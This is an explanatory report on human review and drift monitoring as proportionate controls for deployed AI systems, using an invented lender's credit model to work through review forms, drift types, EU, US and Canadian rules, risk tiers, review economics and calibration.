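# Human Review and Drift Monitoring as Proportionate Controls for Deployed AI Systems

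## What human review and drift monitoring are

Human review and drift monitoring are controls that organisations apply to AI systems already in use. In human review, a person checks a decision that the system has made or proposed, and can change it. In drift monitoring, the organisation measures the system's inputs, outputs or accuracy over time and compares them with an earlier period to detect changes. Both apply to very different systems, such as credit models, programs that flag bleeding on head scans, and AI agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks.

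An AI system is deployed once it does even part of its real work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts partial working operation as deployment, so a trial on the customers of one branch qualifies. A wrong decision can start in any part of the system, which includes more than the model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, also includes the data feeds, the software that runs the model, the application that uses its answers, and the people who operate the system and act on what it produces.

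The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes the provider, which builds a system or has one built and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the full definitions, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments left both unchanged. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer. When the two are separate organisations, each has information the other lacks. The provider knows when it has altered the model, and the deployer knows who the applicants are and what happened to them.

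A control is something an organisation sets up to keep a risk at an acceptable level. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, divides a control into policies, which state what should happen, and procedures, which are the actions that put a policy into effect. For example, "A person decides every application the model is unsure about" is a policy, and the queue, staffing and instruction sheet used to carry it out are part of the procedures. An auditor who is independent of the people running a control examines it and its records, then reports whether it does what those people say it does. Design effectiveness means that the control would work if people carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness means that they did carry it out as written, and that it worked, throughout the period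 under examination.

### An invented lender

In this invented example, a lender's model grants or refuses 10,000 loan applications a month. A full recheck, in which an expert decides every application again from all the evidence without seeing the model's answer, would reverse 4% of the model's decisions, or 400 a month. Each result serves as a label, the correct answer against which the lender scores the model.

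A wrong decision costs the lender £500 on average, so 400 a month cost £200,000. An ordinary review, in which a staff member looks over the application and can see the model's decision, costs £8. Reviewing every application would cost £80,000 a month, and an £8 review may miss errors that a full recheck would find.

Repayment provides a different label, but the lender must wait twelve months for it, during which the model decides another 120,000 applications. The label also exists only for loans the lender granted, so applicants whom the model wrongly refused have no repayment record. The two labels can disagree, since a borrower may lose a job and default on a loan that any expert reading the same file on the day would have granted.

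### Forms of human review

Human review takes four main forms, which differ in when the person acts and in how a case reaches them.

The strictest form of human review is approval before a decision takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person who approves a gate, because the process produces no decision without them. They call a person who can step in, but whom the process does not need, a switch. If the lender's staff must sign each refusal, they are a gate. If they have an hour to veto a refusal before the letter goes out, they are a switch, because the letter goes out even if nobody looks at it. The length of the delay does not matter to Baum and Laux. A lender that holds each day's decisions overnight and releases them after a batch review is still reviewing in advance, because the reviewer can act before any applicant feels the effect.

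Reviewers can instead let the model's decisions take effect at once and later check a sample of a few hundred. This mostly improves future decisions, by leading the organisation to adjust or retrain the model. It can sometimes repair past decisions too. The lender can offer the loan to an applicant it wrongly refused, though it is much harder to recover money it has already lent to someone it should have refused.

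With referral, the system decides most cases itself and passes the rest to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build AI agents, gives typical triggers: the system's confidence falls below a set level, the action is irreversible, or it touches sensitive data. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, adds that an escalation path should specify who receives the case and how quickly they must respond. A referred case needs the reviewer's approval to proceed, but all the others proceed without review, so the protection depends heavily on the rule that picks the cases. A confidence rule, for example, will miss cases where the model is confident but wrong.

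In an appeal, the person affected by a decision starts the review. UK law requires a route of this kind for significant decisions that are fully automated, according to the government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*. Appeals reach cases that no sampling plan or referral rule would have picked. However, applicants wrongly granted a loan have almost no reason to complain, so the errors in a lender's appeals file will nearly all be wrongful refusals.

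In all four forms, a person is a reviewer rather than an observer only if they can change what the system decided or recommended. *LAAF* treats this power to override as a formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output.

The terminology for human review is loose. Baum and Laux point out that researchers use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows a common three-way distinction: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and intervenes in exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. The last role is closer to monitoring, since it involves little attention to individual cases.

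### Three kinds of drift

Monitoring compares current measurements with a baseline, which is an earlier period or dataset that represents normal operation. An alarm threshold is the value of a measure at which someone must act. The lender might use its first three months, when half the applicants rented their homes, as the baseline and require an investigation if the share of renters passes 60%.

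Ordinary software monitoring records whether the service is running and how fast it responds, but not the quality of the model's answers. As Naveed and colleagues explain, a model can keep returning technically valid answers while their quality falls.

What can change is easiest to see in a formula. Write x for the information the model receives about an applicant, y for the correct answer, and f(x) for the model's decision. The share of decisions that are wrong is then

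error rate = Σ P(x) · P(y ≠ f(x) | x)

where the sum runs over all types of applicant. In words: take each type, multiply its share of applications by the chance that the model is wrong about it, and add up the results. Data drift is a change in P(x), the mix of cases. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between a case's features and its correct answer. Performance drift is a change in the error rate itself, or in how costly the errors are, whatever the cause.

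Each can occur without the other two. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are renters and half are homeowners, the model is wrong for 4% of each group, and every error costs the same.

| Situation | Renters: applications (wrong) | Homeowners: applications (wrong) | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 (200) | 5,000 (200) | 400 |
| Data drift only | 7,000 (280) | 3,000 (120) | 400 |
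| Concept drift only | 5,000 (300) | 5,000 (100) | 400 |
| Performance drift only | 5,000 (300) | 5,000 (300) | 600 |

Data drift can occur alone, for example when an advertising campaign brings in more renters. If the model handles them as well as it handles homeowners, the total does not change.

It is harder to construct an example in which concept drift alone leaves the total at 400 errors. With a yes-or-no answer and an unchanged model, any change in P(y | x) changes the error rate for applicants of type x, so the total stays the same only if the increases and decreases cancel. Suppose rents rise and mortgage payments fall, but the application form covers neither, so the applications look exactly as they did before. Each month the model grants loans to 100 renters who can no longer afford them, and those decisions become wrong. It also grants loans to 100 homeowners who could not afford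 them before but now can, and those decisions become right. The total remains 400, so a lender that monitored only the total would miss the drift.

When only performance drift occurs, the model changes while the applicants and the correct answers stay the same. For example, someone installs a new version that gives the wrong answer for 6% of each group.

Real cases usually mix the three. If the advertising campaign raises the number of renters to 7,000 after the concept drift in the table, the model makes 420 errors on renters and 60 on homeowners, for a total of 480. Neither the new economic conditions nor the campaign alone would have changed the total.

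Authors use these names differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies "concept drift" to any change in inputs and answers taken together, and distinguishes "virtual drift" in the inputs from "real drift" in the relation between inputs and answers. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) notes that usage varies, and reserves "concept shift" for cases where the inputs stay fixed. Buyers of a drift detection tool should ask which of these it measures.

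An organisation can detect a change in inputs without labels, but it usually needs labels to detect a change in the relation between inputs and answers. The lender can count its renters right away. To learn that its errors on them have risen from 200 to 300, it needs to either do full rechecks or wait a year and find a way to account for the people it refused.

### Why testing before launch replaces neither control

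A pre-launch test scores one version of the model on one set of cases, with correct answers from one period. In the formula, it holds P(x), P(y | x) and f fixed, but any of them can change the day after. Rao and colleagues add that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They also note that many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, so even a repeated test case may produce a different result in service.

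Some changes cannot appear in a test run before launch, because the launch causes them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of models that influence what they predict, calls this performative drift. For example, brokers might work out which answers on the lender's form lead to a loan and start coaching their clients. The same answers would then come from riskier people, which would change the relation between features and correct decisions.

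Human review would still be needed even if the test had predicted the error rate perfectly, because a rate doesn't show which decisions are wrong. The lender expected errors in 4% of cases and makes 400 wrong decisions a month, as predicted, but someone has to look at individual files to find the applicants affected.

### What each control misses

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "human oversight" broadly enough to cover both human review and drift monitoring, and separates them by level. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the model, the task or the organisation, as when a designer tracks drift and eventually retrains the system.

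The lender's figures show why an organisation needs both levels. If a reviewer checks 40 renters' applications a day, an average of 1.6 are decided wrongly at the baseline and 2.4 after the concept drift in the table. Even a reviewer who caught every error would see less than one extra a day. Because the daily count varies anyway, the reviewer would have little reason to suspect a change. Across 5,000 renters, the same shift adds 100 wrong decisions a month, which a count broken down by type of applicant can reveal.

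Monitoring has the opposite limitation, because tracking the error rate does not correct individual decisions. If the applicants, the correct answers and the model all stay the same for a month, no alarm should go off, but 400 applicants still receive the wrong decision.

Each control also produces information that the other can use. In the scheme that Gaube and colleagues describe, a reviewer who notices a problem too large to fix case by case reports it to the people responsible for the whole system. The lender can also use an alarm about renters to decide which files deserve a closer look. Overrides belong to both controls, since each one changes a single decision and adds to a count that the lender can track. If overrides on renters' applications double in a month, the model may have become worse for renters, or the reviewers may have changed how they work. The lender will need to fully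 recheck some of those files to find out which.

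## Deciding how much control a system needs

An organisation that runs thirty AI systems cannot practically review every decision they make, and for most of the systems it would gain little from doing so. Regulators accept this and ask for control in proportion to risk, but they differ in how much they let the organisation decide for itself.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties on review and monitoring apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. The invented lender's model would be high-risk if it decided applications from people in the EU.

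According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human review of such a system must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the lender, a built-in measure might be a screen that holds each refusal until someone confirms it, and a deployer's measure might be a staffed queue for doubtful cases. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no review rate or sample size.

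The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. Deployers must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They may decide how to organise their staff. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law automatically meets the monitoring duty.

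The European Commission's *Article 72* page requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as an AI system is in use. Their monitoring system must be "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies and the risks". Some of the data will have to come from deployers.

The July 2026 amendments postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the two articles apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The amendments did change Article 72. The Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for monitoring plans, but it must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by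 2 September 2027.

The starting date for Article 72 is less clear. The new dates cover three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists Article 72 as applying to providers of Annex I systems from 2 August 2026. However, Chapter III contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that this monitoring is meant to check, so providers would seem to have nothing to monitor until those take effect.

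If a system enters service before the date set for its type, the Act's high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that launched a credit model in 2026 and left the design unchanged could therefore run it for years without having to meet any of the duties above.

### Materiality in US bank guidance

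The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, gives US banks a way to rank models. It was issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026 and replaced guidance from 2011. The ranking is based on materiality, meaning how much depends on a model, which a bank judges from the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how far the model's output affects business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help it meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks rank higher than others.

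The bank then considers inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity and assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Suppose the invented lender uses a simple scorecard to grant loans and a large neural network to forecast how many customers will phone each day. The neural network has the higher inherent risk, but the scorecard needs more control because wrongly refusing customers loans harms them more than keeping them waiting on the phone.

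If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The lender's phone forecast would become material if managers began using it to decide how many staff to take off loan reviews. Loan decisions would then depend on the forecast, even though the forecast itself hadn't changed.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use both. Until they issue guidance, a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications must decide on its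 own controls. It can still consider exposure and purpose, but it has no agreed way to rate the inherent risk.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government bases particular controls for automated decision systems on a score. Before putting a system into service, a department completes the questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures that reduce it. The risk questions carry up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

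Under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system before it operates, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. According to the May 2026 version of the questionnaire, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

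At every level, the department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions. It cannot avoid these duties by having an officer sign off on each decision, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

The scheme is easy to audit, because anyone can look up which controls a Level III system must have. But because it adds up points, harmless answers about data and design can offset very serious answers about harm. The questions about the impact on people and the environment carry at most 52 points. A system that scored all 52 and nothing elsewhere would reach 31%, which is Level II, and could make decisions without a person. No real system would score zero on everything else.

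A department that earns at least 80% of the points for risk-reducing measures also gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points (53%) would be at Level III, but the reduction brings it to 76.5 points (45%), which is Level II. Under the 2023 table, it would then no longer need a person to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the measures work, but a department earns most of the points for having measures in place, such as an audit trail, even if nobody reads it.

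### From a list of harms to a tier

An organisation outside these schemes can use the US ranking and, as Canada does, attach set controls to each rank. This takes four steps.

A list of harms should state, for each way the system can be wrong, who is worse off and how. The lender's list would start with creditworthy applicants who are refused and borrowers who take on debt they cannot repay. It should also include faults that affect many cases at once, such as a broken data feed that makes every applicant's income look like zero.

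The organisation should rate each harm on four points. Size is how badly one wrong decision hurts the person it affects most. Reach is how many people the same fault could affect before someone notices. Reversibility is how completely the organisation can undo the decision. Speed is how soon the harm follows the decision, and it largely determines which form of review is possible. A loan letter can wait an hour for a reviewer, but a system that blocks suspicious card payments has to act in under a second, so people can only check its decisions afterwards.

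**The worst harm on the list should determine the system's tier.** Averaging the ratings would let several mild harms dilute a severe one, which is also the problem with Canada's points. For the same reason, a harm that is both grave and irreversible should put the system in the top tier even if it would reach only a few people.

**A control scheme needs a review rate and a monitoring frequency.** The table shows what a small scheme might look like. Its rates are illustrative starting points, and no regulator prescribes them.

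| Tier | Worst harm | Human review | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low | Minor and easily undone, such as an email sent to the wrong department | None routinely; people can complain | Inputs and outputs every quarter |
| 2. Moderate | Noticeable but repairable, such as a delayed refund | A random 1% of decisions, checked afterwards | Inputs and outputs every month; accuracy every quarter |
| 3. High | Serious, or hard to undo, such as a wrongly refused loan | Approval in advance for the cases most likely to be wrong; a random 2% of the rest; appeals | Inputs and outputs every week; accuracy every month |
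| 4. Very high | Grave and irreversible, such as a wrong drug dose | Approval in advance for every decision | Continuous, with someone on duty who can stop the system |

The lender's model belongs in Tier 3. Someone who is wrongly refused a loan can lose the home they wanted to buy, and the lender can only partly repair that harm by offering the loan later, since the home may have gone to another buyer. The model also makes 10,000 decisions a month, so a fault would quickly affect many applicants.

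A system that must act before anyone can approve its decisions cannot meet the requirements in the review column for Tiers 3 and 4. If the worst harm it could cause is grave and irreversible, the organisation has to either restrict what the system can do on its own, for example by capping the dose a pump can deliver, or keep it out of service.

Tiers go out of date. Canada requires departments to revisit their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes. Its guidance suggests doing so more often for systems with high volumes, many clients, fast-changing conditions or a rating of Level III or IV. A change of use deserves particular attention because it may not affect the model's measured accuracy. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve warns that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

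### Working out whether review pays

The tier determines the form of review, and the lender can use simple arithmetic to decide how many applications to include. As before, the model makes 400 wrong decisions a month, each costing £500, and an ordinary review costs £8. This example also assumes that reviewers catch half the errors in the decisions they review and wrongly reverse 1% of the correct ones, with each new error also costing £500.

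The lender could review every application, or only the 20% the model is least certain about. Assume that this 20% contains 60% of the errors. Whether a model's certainty is a good way to pick cases is a separate question.

| | Review everything | Review the least certain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Applications reviewed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Model errors among them | 400 | 240 |
| Saved by catching half | £100,000 | £60,000 |
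| Cost of the reviews | £80,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of new errors | £48,000 | £8,800 |
| **Net result per month** | **£28,000 loss** | **£35,200 gain** |

Reviewing every decision loses money mainly because so many decisions are already correct. Wrongly reversing even 1% of the 9,600 correct decisions adds 96 errors, compared with the 200 that reviewers remove. A lender that counted only the errors caught and the reviewers' pay would expect to gain £20,000 a month from full review.

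The same reasoning works for a single application. Let p be the chance that the model's decision is wrong, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, w the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse, L the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. Review pays when

p · c · L > r + (1 − p) · w · L

The left side is the expected saving from review. The right side is the price of the review plus the expected cost of changing a correct decision to a wrong one. With the lender's figures, review saves money on average when p is above about 5.1%. The model is wrong on 4% of all applications, which is below that threshold. Its error rate is 12% in the fifth of applications where it is least certain and 2% in the rest.

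The results depend heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which few organisations know when they set up a review. If everything else stays the same, the net monthly results are:

| Share of errors caught | Review everything | Review the least certain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £88,000 loss | £800 loss |
| 35% | £58,000 loss | £17,200 gain |
| 50% | £28,000 loss | £35,200 gain |
| 65% | £2,000 gain | £53,200 gain |
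| 80% | £32,000 gain | £71,200 gain |

Full review breaks even when reviewers catch 64% of the errors, and selective review when they catch about 21%. The lender can therefore misjudge its reviewers' catch rate by a fair amount and still gain from selective review, but it needs a reliable estimate of that rate if it reviews everything. Selective review does better than full review in every row of the table because reviewing the 8,000 more certain applications loses money. Even if reviewers caught every error in that group, they would save £80,000, while the reviews and the new mistakes would cost £103,200.

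A similar estimate can help the lender decide how often to monitor the system. Suppose a faulty update raises the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 600 a month, which costs an extra £100,000 a month until someone notices. If the fault is equally likely to begin on any day and the next check is sure to find it, quarterly checks find it after a month and a half on average, and monthly checks after half a month. Monthly checks therefore save an average of £100,000 per fault. If the chance of a fault is 10% a quarter, the expected saving is £10,000 a quarter, so the two additional checks are worthwhile if they cost less than £5,000 each. The 10% is close to a guess, and a lender with no history of faults might also try 2% and 30% to see whether its answer changes.

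### Who checks the rating

All of this depends on ratings that an organisation gives its own systems, and a low rating saves it money. The rules leave plenty of room to underestimate risk. Canada's questionnaire tells departments that do not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score, so a system looks safer when the department knows less about it. US banks decide for themselves which models are immaterial. The EU's list of high-risk uses exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and the provider makes that assessment, although it must document its reasoning and the authorities can ask to see it.

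The usual remedy is to have someone else check the rating. SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get things changed. Standing is easy to overlook. If the head of lending can ignore a junior analyst who says the loan model belongs in a higher tier, the analyst's review is not an effective challenge, even if it is independent.

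Canada also puts outside pressure on departments by making them publish their final assessments, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires expert review of every system at Level II or above. But a department that wrongly rates a system at Level I also exempts it from the peer review that might have exposed the mistake. An organisation with its own tiers can reduce this risk by having an independent person re-rate a few randomly chosen Tier 1 systems each year. It should also reverse Canada's rule on unknown answers and use the highest rating until the answer is known.

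These measures reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the challenger usually works for the same employer. Evidence from operation is harder to dispute. If a system in the lowest tier continues to receive complaints that are upheld, its tier is probably wrong, regardless of the questionnaire result.

### Harms that a price hides

The lender's £500 is an average cost to the lender. When the lender wrongly refuses a loan, it loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a home. The US guidance also focuses on the institution's losses, since it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank could follow the guidance closely and still give little weight to an applicant's loss unless it led to a fine or lawsuit against the bank.

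An average also doesn't show who the errors affect. Suppose 500 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants have a disability, and they receive 200 of the 400 wrong decisions. The model would be wrong about 40% of disabled applicants and about 2% of everyone else, but the monthly cost would still be £200,000.

Valuing each error at £769 instead of £500 would make full review break even, but reviewing the 8,000 more certain applications would still achieve almost nothing. Reviewers would correct 80 of the 160 errors there and introduce about 78 new ones, so the lender would spend £64,000 to end up with roughly two fewer wrong decisions. Concern for rights is a good reason to want better reviewers, or an appeal in which the applicant can supply new facts, but a poor reason to have the current reviewers check every application.

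Rights are better considered separately, before any prices are assigned. Article 27 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces in its amended form, requires a rights assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring systems, among others. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harms those groups could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if the harms occur. They must then send the results to the supervising authority. For Annex III systems, this duty also starts in December 2027.

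Article 27 does not specify how much harm is too much, so the organisation has to set its own limits. The lender could decide that the error rate for any group must stay below 8%, twice the overall rate, and that every refused applicant must be able to appeal. It would then use the calculation only to choose among arrangements that meet both conditions. The disability example would fail the first condition, whatever it cost to fix.

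### Rare disasters

Averages also represent very unlikely, very expensive events poorly. Suppose that each month there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a criminal group finds a weakness in the lender's model and obtains £20 million in loans before anyone notices. The expected cost is £20,000 a month, the same as 40 ordinary errors. But a lender that could survive 40 more errors a month indefinitely might not survive losing £20 million once. Its records would be little help in estimating the odds, because there is a 94% chance that five years would pass without such an attack.

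Reviewing the least certain fifth of applications would not offer much protection either, since criminals who understood the model would submit applications that it approved with high confidence. The lender needs to limit the damage. It might cap the total it lends each day, have software enforce the cap, and allow only a named manager to raise it. The lender should base the cap on how large a loss it could survive, which it can work out without estimating how likely the fraud is.

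Disasters can also happen when several systems fail at once. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider risk in aggregate because models may share data, assumptions or methods. If the lender's loan model, fraud model and affordability check all use the same income feed, a fault in that feed can make all three fail. Each system might belong in a middle tier on its own, but the shared feed needs controls that match the worst combined failure.

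### Minimum controls

Because the ratings and estimates can all be wrong, some controls should stay in place whatever the calculation shows. A reasonable minimum for any system that makes or shapes decisions about people would be:

- **An entry on a list of systems**, with a named owner and some regular monitoring. SR 26-2 suggests this much even for immaterial models.
- **A person who can stop the system**, and who knows when to do so. The AI Act requires this ability for high-risk systems.
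- **A way for people to challenge a decision**, as Canada requires at every impact level.
- **A small random sample of decisions for a person to check**, including ones about which the model is confident.
- **A second opinion on the tier** from someone who does not gain from a low one.

The random sample is the control most likely to be dropped on cost grounds. In the lender's case, reviewing 2% of the more certain applications means 160 reviews a month and a net loss of about £1,260, after counting the errors caught and the new ones introduced. In return, the lender gets some evidence on whether most errors are in the least certain fifth of applications, as it assumes. If the model's certainty were unrelated to its errors, selective review would lose £5,600 a month instead of gaining £35,200. The evidence builds up slowly because 160 of the more certain applications contain only about three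 errors, so the lender may want to give some of these applications a full recheck.

Legislators set minimum controls where they think the stakes are too high for case-by-case judgement. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in those areas can do serious harm.

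When the law requires more review than the calculation supports, an organisation can still use the calculation to work out what has to improve. If a person had to check every application, the lender would lose £28,000 a month with its present reviewers. For the lender to break even, the reviewers would have to catch 64% of the model's errors instead of half, or wrongly reverse about 0.4% of its correct decisions instead of 1%.

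## Choosing which decisions a person reviews

Selective review is worthwhile only if the lender picks applications the model is likely to have gotten wrong. In the earlier arithmetic, we assumed that the 2,000 applications the model is least certain about contain 240 of its 400 monthly errors. A random 2,000 would contain only about 80.

### Five ways to pick cases

**Reviewing every decision** avoids the risk that a rule for picking cases will fail, and the law sometimes requires it. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the drawbacks are the cost and the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn.

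**Reviewing the cases where the model is unsure** sends people where errors are most common, provided that the model's certainty is a good guide to its errors. Many models produce a probability along with their answer, so the rule is easy to run. For the lender, it would be the probability that an expert would grant the loan, and a value near 0.5 means that the model is very uncertain.

**Reviewing by consequence** means that a person checks, for example, every loan application above £20,000, regardless of the model's confidence score. The application form states the size of the loan, so the lender doesn't have to rely on that score to choose which cases to review. However, the model may handle large loans well, and size is only a rough guide to harm. Someone who needs £1,500 to repair the car they drive to work may suffer more from a wrong refusal than someone who wants £25,000 for a new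 kitchen.

**Reviewing on request** lets applicants appeal. They often bring facts that the model never had, such as a new job, so a reviewer can make a better decision on appeal than from the original file. But a small number of appeals is weak evidence that the decisions are right, because some applicants don't know they can appeal and others give up and go to another lender.

**Reviewing a random sample** finds few errors relative to its cost. But because every decision has a known chance of selection, reviewers can use the sample to estimate how often the model is wrong in cases nobody had a reason to check.

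### Why the other rules need a random sample

Suppose the lender reviews only the least certain fifth of applications, and a fault then raises the model's error rate on the other 8,000 from 2% to 6% without changing its confidence scores. Errors in that group rise from 160 to 480 a month, but the files reviewers see look the same as before. A rule that sends large loans to review would catch a few of the new errors, and appeals would reveal some wrongful refusals, but the lender could not tell from either how many new errors there were.

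If the lender also fully rechecked a random 160 of those 8,000 applications, it would find about three errors a month before the fault and about ten after it. Each sampled file represents 50 applications, so ten errors suggest roughly 500 in the whole group. Ordinary reviews would underestimate the total because the lender's reviewers miss half the errors.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a breast screening trial that compared standard reading with a strategy in which radiologists did not look at scans the AI rated as low risk. Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers. Only the AI strategy found 54 of them, and only standard reading found 24. For 11 of those 24, the AI had rated the scan as low risk, so no radiologist looked at it under the AI strategy. The researchers could count those 11 because they also had the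 results of standard reading. A clinic that used only the AI strategy would have learned of them later, if at all.

A small random sample will probably miss errors this rare. If one confident decision in 2,000 is wrong, a random sample of 160 has about an 8% chance of including any of these errors. When rare errors are serious, an organisation needs a much larger sample, or evidence from what happens to people later.

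The lender should also record why it picked each file. If it pooled the 2,000 uncertain applications with the 160 random ones, it would count about 243 errors in 2,160 files and might conclude that the model is wrong 11% of the time, when the true rate is 4%. With the reasons on record, it can count each error in the uncertain files once and each error in the random files 50 times, which gives a total of about 400 errors.

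### When a single review pays

A short formula can show whether a particular case is worth a person's time. Let x be the model's probability that the lender should grant the loan. If the lender leaves the decision to the model, the model picks the more likely answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. For example, at x = 0.7 it grants the loan and is right 70% of the time, and at x = 0.2 it refuses and is right 80% of the time.

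Now suppose that a person sees x, looks at the file and decides. Call the chance that this person is right V(x). The notation comes from Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, an economics paper that they revised in August 2026. The review changes the chance of a correct decision by V(x) minus the larger of x and 1 − x. If L is the cost of an error and r the cost of a review, review pays when

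(V(x) − max(x, 1 − x)) · L > r

This restates the earlier rule. V(x) combines the errors that reviewers catch with the new ones they make, and it can vary with the level of certainty. An organisation can estimate V(x) using only a record of how often its reviewers were right at each value of x.

As the cost of an error, L, rises, a smaller improvement in accuracy is enough to justify a review. An £8 review has to raise the chance of a correct decision by at least 1.6 percentage points if an error costs £500, but by only 0.16 points if it costs £5,000. If reviewers are less accurate than the model on some kind of case, reviewing those cases isn't worthwhile at any value of L.

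### Calibration

The formula works only if x is calibrated, which means, for example, that an expert would grant about 70% of the applications to which the model gives a probability of 0.7.

Suppose the model gives a group of applications a score of 0.95, but an expert would grant only 80% of them. The lender's reviewers decide 85% of them correctly. By the formula, review would lower accuracy by ten points, so the lender leaves these files to the model. In fact, review would raise accuracy by five points, a gain worth £25 a file, at a cost of £8. An underconfident model leads the lender to make the opposite mistake of paying people to review decisions that the model makes more accurately.

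The usual fix is to take past cases with known answers, group them by the model's raw score, and replace each score with the share of yes answers in its group. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 200 groups. The lender would have to fully recheck cases to get the answers, so it might have to use only ten groups.

Recalibrated scores can still be wrong for particular groups. If the model gives 0.8 to equal numbers of renters and homeowners, and the true shares are 0.7 for renters and 0.9 for homeowners, it is calibrated overall but wrong about both groups. Concept drift can also undo recalibration, since it changes the correct answers while the scores stay the same. A calibrated model may still be useless for choosing which cases a person reviews. A model that gave every applicant the lender's overall approval rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be identical and so provide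 no basis for choosing between cases.

With language models, it also matters how the organisation obtains the probability. Agarwal and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 73.3% of statements correctly when they used the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word, but 67.5% when they prompted it to give a probability.

### A test with fact-checkers

To measure V(x), Agarwal and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% were true. Participants saw each statement with a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's calibrated probability that the statement was true. GPT-4o had no internet access. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy.

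In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the model on its own, but which did better depended on the model's confidence. Where the model gave a probability of 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time, while the model could do no better than chance. Where it gave less than 0.33 or more than 0.69, participants were less accurate than the model.

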